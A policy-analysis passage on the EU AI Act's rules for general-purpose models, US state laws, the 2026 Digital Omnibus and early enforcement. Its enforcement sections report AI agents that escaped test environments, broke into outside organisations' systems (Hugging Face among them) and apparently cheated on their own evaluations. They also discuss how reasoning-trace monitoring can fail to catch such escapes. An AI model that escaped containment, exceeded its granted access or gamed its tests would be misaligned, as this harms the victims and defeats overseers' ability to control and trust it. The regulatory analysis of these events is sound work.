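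Much of the likeness between the EU code and California's SB 53 comes from a shared source. The code's drafters and California's legislators both started from policies that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already had and turned them into duties, so the two texts would look alike even if neither group had read the other's work. Similarly, SB 53's definition of an AI model matches the EU AI Act's definition of an AI system almost word for word because both follow the OECD's definition.

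Another definition does look European. SB 53 defines a "foundation model" as one trained on a broad data set, designed "for generality of output" and adaptable to "a wide range of distinctive tasks". The European Parliament used nearly the same three-part definition in its June 2023 version of the AI Act, including the unusual word "distinctive". EU negotiators later replaced it with the definition of a general-purpose model, so it does not appear in the final Act. The wording may have reached California through an intermediate text. The idea itself is American, since Stanford researchers coined the term "foundation model" in 2021 for models trained on broad data that people can adapt to many tasks.

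The computing threshold in California's SB 53 comes from President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which imposed reporting duties on developers whose models took more than 10²⁶ "integer or floating-point operations" to train. SB 53 uses the same number and phrase. If California had wanted to match the EU, it would have chosen the EU's lower threshold of 10²⁵, which covers more models.

California also passed up a chance to rely on the code. In August 2025, OpenAI asked Governor Newsom to treat companies that signed the EU code as compliant with the state's requirements. The enacted law lets the state's emergency office accept equivalent rules for incident reporting, but only federal ones.

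### How the states copied one another

New York's law, by comparison, plainly copies California's. In the text on the New York State Senate's site, the ten subjects that a developer's framework must cover match California's one for one, and the definitions of a foundation model and of catastrophic risk are the same. The legislature also repeated California's finding about industry best practice almost word for word.

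New York's law originally differed more from California's. Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it, and Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the result. Lawmakers replaced a test based on computing power for the largest developers with California's revenue threshold. They also cut the maximum penalties by nine-tenths, so a first violation can now cost a developer $1 million instead of $10 million, and a later one $3 million instead of $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. These changes brought the law closer to California's and further from the EU's rules, which carry much larger penalties. New York kept a few provisions of its own, such as the 72-hour deadline and an office that can write further rules and charge developers for its running costs.

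Illinois followed with its own law in July 2026. Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) describes it as modelled on California's and New York's laws, and Davis Wright Tremaine finds the same template in all three. Cooley, another law firm, also lists parts of the AI Act among the frameworks the Illinois law builds on, in *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). That is a lawyer's comparison for clients and doesn't establish what legislators read. Senator Cunningham's separate bill, which refers to the EU's safety requirements, is better evidence that Illinois legislators knew of the code.

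Illinois's main addition, a yearly independent audit starting in 2028, has no equivalent in California's or New York's law, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The auditor may see unredacted documents but cannot have a financial interest in the developer, which must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. States are also experimenting with outside checks more broadly. In its 2026 session, California passed two bills, AB 1405 and SB 813, that create an official framework for AI audits. It is the third state to do so, after Connecticut and Virginia, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). Crum's experimentalist theory describes this pattern better than the Brussels effect does, because the states are watching and adding to one another's laws.

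Bradford's theory also predicts that companies already complying with EU rules will ask for similar ones at home. OpenAI is a mixed case. It signed the code in 2025 but opposed California's SB 53. By August 2026 it was asking the state to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). OpenAI's own models had attacked another company a month earlier, and that attack is a more obvious motive for the request than a year of following European rules.

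### The proposals in Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had made three major proposals for advanced AI, none of which was law, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), an article in Transformer. All three would set up a regulator inside the Commerce Department, give the government a way to stop a dangerous model and leave stricter state laws in place. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, whereas a signatory to the EU code can release one on the day it submits its report. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended harm their models do to third parties. With either the MONITOR Act or the SAFE AI Act, Congress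 could go further than the EU code without having copied it. A federal law would also matter more to the states than EU rules, because California, New York and Illinois can accept equivalent federal rules.

### What kind of influence this is

The evidence suggests that a few countries have borrowed parts of the Act's general scheme and that others have deliberately rejected it. South Korea is the clearest case of borrowing. It adopted the idea of regulating by risk but refused the inspections and fines that the EU uses to enforce its version. Peru and perhaps Chile have copied more, but they have little power over the companies that build the most capable models.

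The American laws on those models were mostly developed independently of the EU's, though they share many sources with them and apparently borrow one definition from the EU. A phrase from 2023 isn't enough to credit the EU with SB 53. The lack of any mention of EU influence in the legislative record doesn't rule it out either, since the record also doesn't show where that phrase came from. The people who write AI policy read one another's drafts, and some of what they learn never appears in a committee analysis.

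The EU still gains some benefit from the laws' shared origins. Because the laws have a similar structure, a developer can write one document for both California and the EU, as OpenAI has done, and officials in either place can compare it with what the company told the other. This helps the EU as a possible reference point for other governments, even though it did nothing to spread its rules. But no American state has yet agreed to accept compliance with EU rules in place of compliance with its own.

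By 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions that decide which models and developers SB 53 covers. The law requires the department to consider thresholds in international standards and to align with a federal definition where that suits the law's purposes, but it does not mention foreign laws. If the department cited the EU's threshold or the code as a reason for a change, that would be better evidence of European influence than anything in the record of SB 53 so far.

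## Whether the EU has held to its own rules under pressure

A government that relies on the EU's rules, as one Illinois bill proposed, needs some confidence that they will last. In July 2026 the EU postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, six days before the first were due to begin. But it kept the duties for general-purpose models, and the Commission gained its power to enforce them on the date set in the original law.

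### A late code and a refused pause

The Act set a deadline of 2 May 2025 for the code of practice, but the code appeared on 10 July, nearly ten weeks late and 23 days before the duties it explains took effect. The Commission did not postpone those duties to make up for the delay.

The experts published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025. Their later changes made the copyright commitments firmer but removed the protections for whistleblowers.

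The US government also opposed the draft code. Its mission to the EU wrote to the Commission about it in April 2025, shortly before the code missed its deadline. The letter did not necessarily cause the delay, because the experts were also dealing with comments from more than 1,000 participants. Despite the objection, the code kept the copyright rules and the detailed reports to officials, and Google was still complaining about both when it signed.

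In early July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, called for a two-year pause in the AI Act that would have covered both general-purpose models and high-risk systems. The Commission refused, published the code a week later and let the duties for models take effect on 2 August. Four months after refusing, it proposed delaying only other parts of the Act.

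### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The Commission published that proposal, the Digital Omnibus on AI, on 19 November 2025. ("Omnibus" is the EU's term for a law that amends several others at once.) According to Cooley, the Commission's main reason was that the technical standards for high-risk systems were not ready, so companies had no settled way to show that they complied. The Commission wanted the duties to start once it had confirmed that standards and other guidance were available, or on set final dates at the latest. Parliament and the member states dropped the condition and made the final dates the fixed start dates.

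Negotiators reached a political deal on 7 May 2026. Parliament approved the text on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The member states approved it on 29 June, and the law took effect on 27 July. The official text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), leaves the timetable as follows.

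| Part of the AI Act | Original start | Start after the omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices and toys | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Ban on AI-generated child sexual abuse material and on sexual images of real people without their consent | Not in the original Act | 2 December 2026 |
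| Duties of general-purpose model providers | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| The Commission's power to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |

The new ban made the Act stricter. A company may not sell a system intended to produce such material. It also breaks the law if an ordinary system lacks reasonable safeguards and users can foreseeably and repeatedly get the material from it without major technical changes. The regulation's examples include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse and filtering its output. The first two safeguards change the model itself, so a developer that chose them would probably protect people outside Europe too.

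Other amendments loosened the rules. Companies must take measures to help their staff learn about AI, but no longer have to ensure that staff know enough about it. A component that only assists users or improves a product's performance does not count as a safety component unless its failure would endanger people's health or safety. AI in machinery will mostly fall under separate machinery law. Some of the concessions that the Act reserved for small companies now also apply to slightly larger ones.

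Lawmakers also rejected part of the Commission's proposal. Cooley reports that the Commission wanted to end the requirement for companies to register a system in the EU database when they had themselves judged it exempt from the high-risk class. Parliament and the member states kept the requirement but simplified it. They also restored the rule that companies may use sensitive personal data, such as data on ethnicity or health, to find and correct bias only when strictly necessary.

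### What it changed for model developers

The regulation does not amend Articles 51 to 55 on models and their providers' duties, or Article 101 on fines. It does give developers one new permission, to use sensitive data to correct bias in a model if they meet the necessity test.

If another firm builds a developer's model into a high-risk system, the two must agree in writing what information and technical access the firm needs to comply with the Act. The amended law adds fines for developers that neglect this duty. The fines will matter only once the high-risk rules start, but they strengthen the firm's position when it asks the developer for information.

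The largest change is that the AI Office is now the only authority supervising products that developers build on their own models, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. This includes products where one company in a corporate group makes the model and another makes the product. National authorities generally still supervise a tutoring app that a start-up builds on OpenAI's model. They also generally still supervise certain sensitive systems, such as those used in critical infrastructure, policing, border control, banking and the courts, even when one company makes both the model and the product. The AI Office also supervises AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines.

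For the products it supervises, the office can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms during an inspection. It can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover on a company that refuses to cooperate. For a company with annual turnover of €10 billion, the maximum would be about €1.4 million a day.

These powers do not extend to models. For models, the office still has only the information requests, evaluations, orders and fines in the original Act. Officials could therefore inspect OpenAI's Irish offices in a case about ChatGPT, but apparently not in a case about the model behind it. This limit may matter less in practice, because the regulation allows officials to use what they find for the purposes of the AI Act, which include supervising models. A document from a product inspection might therefore also help in a case about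 a model.

The regulation requires the EU to give the AI Office adequate resources, but only within the normal budget procedure. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reports that the office had 145 employees in July and that the Commission had proposed 38 more for its new enforcement work. The additional posts depend on the EU's 2027 budget.

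### The amendment to the article on codes

The omnibus left the duties in Articles 51 to 56 and their dates unchanged, but its official text replaces the sixth paragraph of Article 56, which governs codes of practice. Cooley lists all six articles as unaffected, which is right except for that amendment.

Under the old paragraph, the AI Office and the member states' AI Board assessed whether a code was adequate, and the Commission could then approve it by legal act for the whole EU. Under the new one, the Commission makes the assessment itself, although it must take "utmost account" of the Board's opinion, and it can no longer approve a code by legal act. According to the regulation, codes have "limited legal effect", so formal approval was not strictly necessary.

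The amendment changes little for current signatories, because they may still rely on any code that the Commission has assessed as adequate. The Commission also keeps its power to write common rules if a code proves inadequate. But the code has lost one way of gaining legal weight, and a future government that wanted to rely on it would be using a text that the EU itself describes as having limited effect.

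The Board's smaller role could also matter at the code's next review, because the Commission both assesses the code and conducts the EU's trade negotiations with the United States. If the US government pressed for a weaker code, the member states would now give an influential opinion on whether it was adequate, rather than formally sharing in the decision as they did before.

### Did the delay protect the law or weaken it?

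One argument for the delay is that in 2026 standards were late and several countries had not set up the authorities that were supposed to enforce the rules. According to the regulation, keeping the original date would have raised companies' costs without good reason. A company might have spent heavily on a compliance system and then had to rebuild it when the standards appeared, while a competitor in a country without a working authority did nothing. On this view, delaying the rules until officials can enforce them makes the law more credible.

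One objection is that the cuts were too small. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive and calls the amendments "more cosmetic than real". In this view, the EU only delayed the problem. The official text partly supports this, because most of the high-risk duties remain and will apply later. If those duties are too heavy, companies will have the same reason to ask for relief in 2027.

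Trade unions have the opposite worry. Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, imagine a forklift whose AI should detect a collision and brake but fails to recognise a person. No record shows whether the sensors or the training data were at fault. The omnibus took machinery out of the directly applicable high-risk rules and gave the Commission until August 2028 to put equivalent safeguards into machinery law. Manufacturers may use the AI Act's standards in the meantime, but Ståhl and Romani point out that standards can't create protections the law doesn't guarantee.

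The delay can also exempt some systems permanently. The Act generally covers a high-risk system that was on the market before the start date only if its design later changes significantly, so moving the start date also moved this cut-off. A company that first sells a recruitment program in November 2027 can keep selling the same design to private employers after the duties begin in December, without meeting them. Under the original dates, the program would have had to comply from its first sale. Software changes often, so many products will eventually lose this exemption, but companies now have a reason to launch early and then avoid major redesigns.

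Critics can also argue that each delay teaches companies to wait for the next one. Take a company that must decide whether to prepare for the December 2027 date, with invented figures:

- If it prepares early and the date moves again, it wastes €400,000.
- If it waits and the date holds, rushed work costs it an extra €600,000.

Let p be the company's estimate of the chance of another delay. Waiting is cheaper on average when

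400,000 × p > 600,000 × (1 − p)

which means when p is above 60%. One postponement might not convince the company that a second is so likely, but a second would make a third much easier to believe in. The supporters' best answer is that standards also change the calculation. Once they exist, the EU loses its main reason for another delay, and a company that prepares early is less likely to have to redo the work.

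Neither the 2025 campaign nor the omnibus delayed the duties of developers of general-purpose models. The official reason for delaying the high-risk rules did not apply to models, since developers could already use the code to comply without waiting for standards. The code's late arrival caused trouble, but having it in place may have kept the rules for models from being postponed too.

### American threats and the rules for models

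The strongest outside pressure on the EU's technology laws has come from the Trump administration, mainly through trade threats. Many involve Section 301 of the US Trade Act of 1974, which lets the president impose tariffs and other sanctions on countries whose trade practices the United States finds unjustifiable, unreasonable or discriminatory.

On 5 September 2025, President Trump threatened a Section 301 investigation after the EU fined Google about $3.5 billion for favouring its own online advertising services (The Washington Times, 2025). That December, the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) warned that it might impose fees or restrictions on European services. Accounting Today's *US threatens to retaliate against EU firms over digital tax* lists Mistral AI, SAP and DHL among the companies that USTR said had enjoyed free access to the American market. The EU replied that it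 would keep enforcing its rules "without discrimination", according to LexisNexis' *U.S. threatens retaliation over ‘unreasonable’ EU tech regulations* (2025).

Mistral's inclusion shows that a dispute about one law can affect companies regulated under another. The company could lose American business because of European taxes or fines unrelated to its models.

By 2026 the dispute centred on the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large platforms. *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies* (2026), by the Washington think tank ITIF, reported that the US and the EU had begun talks about the law by April and set out how a trade investigation might work if the talks failed. On 21 July, Stanciuc's *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules* (2026) reported that members of Congress wanted an investigation into both the Digital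 Markets Act and the Digital Services Act, which governs how online platforms handle content and other risks.

Two days later the Commission fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act for steering users of its search engine and app store towards its own services. On 24 July Trump wrote that the United States was "not a 'PIGGYBANK' for Europe" and would immediately open a Section 301 investigation. *Trump says the US will investigate EU trade practices* (Superville and Binkley, 2026) reports that he predicted the penalties would be "entirely reversed" and the EU would face a substantial tariff. Trump also claimed that the EU had fined American companies without explanation, which *Trump threatens EU with tariff probe over Google, tech fines* (Hallam, 2026) describes as false.

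The United States had announced new tariffs on the EU and many other trading partners the day before. Their stated purpose was to punish countries for failing to keep out goods made with forced labour, and they were not a response to the fine.

Transport Topics' *Trump threatens EU tariffs after Google fine* reports that a new investigation would have taken months, and that Trump has carried out some tariff threats and retreated from others. USTR's list of press releases up to 19 November includes no announcement of a case against the EU's digital rules. Such a case would probably have appeared there, because the list includes the opening of other Section 301 cases, such as one in June about German drug prices. Its absence doesn't prove that officials had dropped the idea.

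None of this pressure has visibly affected the rules for models. USTR's statement on the day of the fine, *Ambassador Greer Issues Statement on the European Union Creating Uncertainty* (2026), complained about the Digital Markets Act and a state-backed loan to Airbus, and did not mention the AI Act. The July threat can't explain the omnibus, because negotiators had agreed on its contents in May. Earlier threats could have encouraged the Commission to propose it, but the omnibus would have been a strange concession to Washington, because it delayed rules that many European companies had to follow and kept the ones aimed at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The Commission's powers over those companies began on schedule, nine days after Trump's post.

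Pressure could still affect how officials use those powers, and that would be much harder to see, because a regulator that decides against a fine doesn't have to publish its reasons. Of the seven companies likely to need the code's safety chapter, all but Mistral are American, so a large fine under the AI Act would probably start a similar argument. The fine could also be larger. Google's maximum under the AI Act would be roughly ten times the €890 million fine that angered Trump.

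The Google case is some evidence against the idea that the EU will back down. The Commission imposed that fine after two rounds of threats and while it was negotiating with the US about the law behind it. However, the Commission had years of experience with competition cases against Google, and it has never fined anyone for a poor assessment of systemic risk. Before its AI Act powers took effect, researchers and campaign groups wrote to its leaders, arguing that the system's credibility depends on officials using penalties where appropriate. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind the letter, told Soares that the first three to six months of enforcement would probably "set the tone for years".

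### Further changes and a possible global agreement

The Commission has continued preparing for the postponed high-risk rules. According to Uuk, in November 2026 it asked for comments by 15 January on a template for assessing how a high-risk system could affect people's fundamental rights. Some organisations must make this assessment from December 2027. This work makes another delay harder to justify, since unfinished guidance was one of the reasons for the first.

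More simplification is due, though. By August 2027 the Commission must specify where companies can skip some of the AI Act's high-risk requirements because another EU product law gives equal protection. Under the regulation, these exemptions must not reduce the overall level of protection. Companies will probably ask for broad exemptions, so the decision will show how firmly the Commission applies that condition. The decision does not affect the duties of model providers.

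The EU is also trying again to negotiate AI rules with other governments. Uuk summarises a Financial Times report that officials see a better chance of a global pact since the Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November midterm elections. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said working with Congress offered an opening but would take time. Virkkunen is pursuing the subject through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations. She argues that incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face often cross borders and are likely to happen again.

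These efforts have not yet produced an agreement. Canada has proposed an international Technology Stability Board for AI, and the open letter calling for stronger checks on companies' claims also urged EU leaders to support the board. The letter treats the board as an addition to the AI Act, and calls for full enforcement of both the Act and the code in the meantime. A pact could put pressure on the EU's rules if the United States demanded weaker enforcement in return for joining. The EU would then have to weigh a US commitment against the legal powers it already has.

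## What the first months of enforcement show

The Commission's enforcement powers over developers of general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. By 6 December it had not announced a fine, an order to change or withdraw a model, or a binding commitment from any developer. It had sent formal questions to more than 30 companies and was reportedly preparing its first full cases, against OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents had gained access to other organisations' systems.

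### Dialogue before formal demands

Officials had said that little would change in August. The AI Office prefers technical compliance dialogues, informal talks in which it assesses developers' compliance and answers their questions. The European Commission expected to "intensify" these talks after 2 August and to use its formal powers only if they were not enough.

An engineer will probably describe a weak test more candidly in a technical meeting than in a letter that lawyers have checked, and officials learn which questions to ask before they have to put them in writing. Mätzler, whose firm represents providers in the EU, found the office "very cooperative" in the first year. But the talks are private, so outsiders can't tell whether any company changed its practices because of them.

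Meanwhile the Commission prepared for formal cases. Its procedural rules, described on the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* page, took effect on 10 August. They cover how officials get technical access to a model, choose outside experts, and open and close a case that may end in a fine. They also cover a company's access to the file and its written response to preliminary findings.

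The AI Office opened a secure channel for whistleblowers and another for firms to complain about the developer of a model they build on, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. A small regulator needs such tips because insiders know about problems that officials wouldn't think to ask about. The office gets technical advice from its lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of Oxford, and a panel of 60 independent experts. The Commission's list of panel members includes Matthias Samwald and Yoshua Bengio, who helped write the code's safety chapter.

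### The requests of 24 August

The Commission sent its first formal requests, titled "Simple request for information", three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect. Under EU competition law, a company may decline to answer a "simple" request but may not answer it falsely. Euractiv describes a similar process under the AI Act, in which the Commission can send a second request if a company ignores the first, and the company risks a fine if it ignores the second.

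There were two sets of questions. The one on safety went to some developers of the most advanced models. Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, told Euractiv that it covered:

- how the company protects its models and physical infrastructure, so that neither people nor an AI can steal a model
- how much access outside evaluators get, and what the company does with safety recommendations from outsiders
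- how the company monitors the use of a model after release

The code's safety chapter covers all of these, so a signatory should have had most of the answers in its files. In October Virkkunen added that the security questions also asked whether models run in environments they cannot break out of (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). This detail looks like a response to the summer's events.

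The copyright questions went to more than 30 companies that had not published adequate summaries of their training data or had not adequately answered informal enquiries. The Commission has not named any recipients of either set of questions. Borak reported that some recipients were in Asia, so Chinese developers may be among them.

The office can request information from a company without accusing it of anything, and a company that received no safety questions may still have safety problems. The office might not have asked because it was already in close dialogue with the company, or because the company's models were not powerful enough to interest the safety team.

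The companies' replies are not public, and no copyright case is known to have followed. The clearest effect of enforcement came before the letters were sent. As 2 August arrived, AIAL, the Dublin research group that counts training summaries, noticed that many more providers had published one. This duty takes little effort to meet, and anyone with a web browser can check whether a provider has met it. Only a company and the AI Office can know whether the safety questions led the company to improve its security.

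### The summer incidents

On 16 July Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models, disclosed that it had contained an attack by an autonomous AI agent and reported it to law enforcement. It didn't know who was responsible. Five days later OpenAI announced that its own models had carried out the attack, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The models had escaped the closed environment in which OpenAI was testing their cybersecurity skills.

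*EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic then searched the records of 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents in which a model had gained unauthorised access to an outside organisation. The company blamed a misunderstanding with a testing partner. It halted all such tests on 23 July and informed the affected organisations on 27 July.

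| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who discovered it | Hugging Face, independently | Anthropic, by reviewing old tests |
| Outside organisations | Hugging Face at first; by 1 October OpenAI had warned more than 100 of possible access | Three |
| Models | GPT-5.6 Sol, already on sale in Europe, and a more capable unreleased model | Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an unreleased test model |
| When the Commission learned | Before OpenAI went public, by an official's account | Before Anthropic went public, by the same account |

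Other developers have had similar trouble. On 18 September, Google said that a Gemini model had accessed three real companies' systems during a test (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). Faisal reports that Virkkunen counted more than 20 loss-of-control incidents at leading AI companies in 2026.

The evidence that the Commission heard early comes from one of its officials, who told reporters on 31 July that both companies had privately informed it before the news was public, according to *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*. The remark includes no dates. In OpenAI's case, "public" probably means 21 July, when the company admitted responsibility, because on 16 July even the victim didn't know whose agents were involved. Without knowing when OpenAI itself found out, outsiders can't tell whether it met the code's five-day deadline for serious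 cybersecurity breaches.

Still, both companies told a European regulator about serious failures before they told the public, at a time when that regulator couldn't fine them, which is a point in favour of the EU's system. An earlier Euractiv report said OpenAI gave its notice under the AI Act. That doesn't mean OpenAI accepted that it had to notify, since a company may report an incident it could have kept quiet about to avoid arguing later over whether it should have reported it.

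### From voluntary documents to formal questions

Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents about the incidents. According to Constantin's summary of Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), the office judged these documents insufficient and sent formal requests. Faisal dates the requests to 14 October, but that was the day Virkkunen spoke about enforcement in Dublin, so the requests may have gone out earlier.

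The office has not published its reasons, but its questions suggest what was missing. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, it wanted more detail on the breaches and on whether they had affected organisations in the EU. In July, OpenAI's account concerned a break-in at one company, but by October it included warnings to more than 100 organisations. An official relying on the July account would have badly underestimated the problem. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents small European technology companies, objected that almost everything known about the incident came from the company that had caused it.

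Uuk reported that in November the Commission asked both companies for more information about how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

That last question concerns one of the industry's main safeguards. Many AI models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers use software to search this text for signs of trouble. In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, an analysis for the think tank cep, Küsters doubts that this offers much practical protection. A person may be able to spot the problem when reading one agent's record, but software searching millions of records may not flag it in time. If Küsters is right, a company could truthfully tell the AI Office that it monitors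 its agents and still fail to detect the next escape in time.

The Commission's tone had hardened by then. On 11 September its spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order", and added that the Commission could in extreme cases withdraw or recall a model. According to Cornelißen (2026) in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, it is new for the Commission to mention a recall publicly in connection with particular incidents. A recall would be an odd remedy here, because it could take GPT-5.6 Sol away from European customers but would not affect a stronger model that OpenAI had never released, or how the company runs its tests.

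On 4 December Bloomberg reported that formal proceedings against both companies could open that month or in January. Stanciuc quotes the Commission's reply that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers. Opening proceedings would not establish that either company had broken the law.

The Commission took a while even to ask questions. About twelve weeks passed between OpenAI's public admission and Virkkunen's speech in Dublin, ten of them after the Commission gained the power to demand answers. Officials may have learned a lot through informal talks in that time. But if they knew of the incidents before the public did, they were late in formally asking, in October, whether European organisations were among the victims.

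### Does the Act cover a model under test?

The most likely defence for both companies is that the AI Act didn't apply to what they were doing. Most of a provider's duties depend on placing a model on the market, and Article 2(8) also excludes "any research, testing or development activity" that takes place before then. The exclusion doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, to gather data. An agent that leaves a laboratory without permission doesn't fit that definition well.

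On the narrow reading, the exclusion settles the question. Küsters thinks it probably puts the Hugging Face incident outside the Act's reporting duty, and the lawyers in Constantin's article make the same objection about testing in general. The exclusion is sensible because developers need to find out what a model can do before they sell it, and a law that punished them for tests that went wrong might lead them to run fewer.

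The strongest of several arguments for the broad reading is that GPT-5.6 Sol was already available in Europe, as the Digital SME Alliance points out, so its provider had a duty to secure it and report serious incidents. Article 2(8) excludes testing before a release, and that exclusion is hard to apply to a model customers are already using. OpenAI could answer that it was testing a version it had never offered to anyone, perhaps with fewer safeguards. The Commission's guidelines weaken that answer because they treat all versions from the same large pre-training run as one model. The unreleased model might even count as already on the market if it came from the same run as a released one, though only OpenAI knows whether it did.

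Another argument is that Article 55 requires developers to assess and mitigate systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development", as well as from its sale and use. This fits what Bloomberg's sources said, that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Developers must also notify the Commission of a very large model while they are still building it, so lawmakers clearly meant to cover at least some of what happens before release. A defence lawyer would argue from the same rule that lawmakers knew how to write a duty that starts early, and did so only for notification.

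According to Faisal, Commission officials think the research exemption no longer protects a test once an escaped agent has affected people outside the laboratory, such as Hugging Face's users in the EU. This makes sense as policy, since there is less reason to leave researchers alone when their work harms strangers. But it is the weakest of these arguments as a reading of the text, because the exemption in Article 2(8) depends on when an activity takes place, and the article doesn't mention consequences.

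| Situation | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| A company tests a model that is on sale in the EU | Covered, unless the test is part of developing something new | Covered |
| It tests an unreleased version from the same pre-training run | Exempt until that version's release | Covered, as the same model |
| It tests an entirely new model, which stays in the laboratory | Exempt, apart from notification | Largely the same |
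| It tests an entirely new model, which gets into outside systems | Exempt | Covered if people or organisations in the EU are affected |
| Its staff use an unreleased model for everyday work | Mostly exempt | Covered if the work is essential to a service for EU customers or affects people's rights there |

The Commission could avoid some of this by building its case around products. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face to cheat on their own evaluation. If a model can get the answers to a test, its score is weak evidence of its abilities. Article 55 requires developers to evaluate their models with state-of-the-art methods, so officials could ask how reliable OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol were without deciding whether the Act covers the escape.

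The Commission may also have trouble penalising the incidents because of when they happened. OpenAI's took place before 2 August, and so did Anthropic's, since Anthropic had halted its tests by then. The duties had applied for almost a year, but the Commission couldn't yet enforce them. The companies might argue that it may not punish conduct from before that date, and the Commission might reply that the conduct was already unlawful and only the penalty was new. It would have a stronger case over what the companies did, or failed to do, after 2 August. Its November question about what they have changed since the incidents suggests that it is looking at this later conduct.

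The dispute affects more than two fines. Both cases involved an unreleased model, and OpenAI's was more capable than the one on sale. If developers start keeping their strongest models for internal use, the narrow reading would leave the EU supervising only the less capable ones. An internal model could spend months writing code and running experiments, including work on its own successor, without any European official seeing a risk assessment. The panel of experts evidently thinks this possible, since it held a special meeting on 9 October about loss of control, the difficulty of monitoring models, and AI that improves itself.

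The Commission's rule on internal use helps only partly. Suppose a developer uses an unreleased model to write most of the software behind its chatbot. Officials could call that use essential to a service for European customers, but the developer could reply that its engineers would have written the same software anyway, more slowly. California's law doesn't have this gap, because large developers must send the state regular summaries of risks from internal use whether or not they sell the model.

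The Commission has a good argument about released models and an uncertain one about unreleased ones. Only a decision upheld by the EU's Court of Justice, or an amendment to the Act, would settle the question. When Regnier was asked about OpenAI's agents in September, the Commission declined to say which versions of the models were available in the EU, and much of the dispute depends on that.

### Thirty-eight people and a model they couldn't demand

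Fewer than half of the AI Office's 145 staff supervise advanced models. A Commission official told Soares that 38 worked in the AI safety team and 34 in the team for regulation and compliance. Other counts are similar. Stan puts the evaluation unit at 36, and Virkkunen told the European Parliament in June that the safety unit had over 40 staff, most of them with technical backgrounds.

About eight companies probably have models in the systemic-risk class, counting the likely signatories and Meta. The safety team therefore has fewer than five people per company, and they also handle model reports, incident reports and international work. If the EU's 2027 budget funds the 38 extra posts the Commission has proposed, and all of them go to the safety team, the team will have 76 people, still fewer than the 100 that the safety chapter's drafters wanted. Christoph cites a recommendation by the organisation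 Pour Demain for at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

If officials wanted to read all 141,006 test records in Anthropic's review themselves, at ten minutes each, they would need about 23,500 hours, or more than 15 weeks of full-time work by all 38 members of the safety team. They will have to check samples, use software, or trust the company's own search. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI told Soares that the office should therefore concentrate on the few developers of the most capable models, without waiting for a major incident.

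The EU needs access to models as well as expertise to enforce its rules. In the spring, the AI Office could ask for access to Anthropic's Mythos model but could not insist on it, so the EU depended on the company's cooperation. The model's cybersecurity abilities had caused alarm, and Piotr Müller, a Polish member of the European Parliament, asked whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules on such models. Anthropic offered access to ENISA, the EU cybersecurity agency that supports the Commission, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*.

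Virkkunen replied to Müller that access would become mandatory in August "where necessary". That is a real change, and Britain's institute still has no comparable power. But the power applies only to models that the Act covers. A developer that had kept a model off the EU market could refuse to give officials access on the same grounds it would use to contest a fine, so the dispute over testing affects the AI Office's access to models as well as its ability to impose fines.

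### The pace of the Digital Services Act

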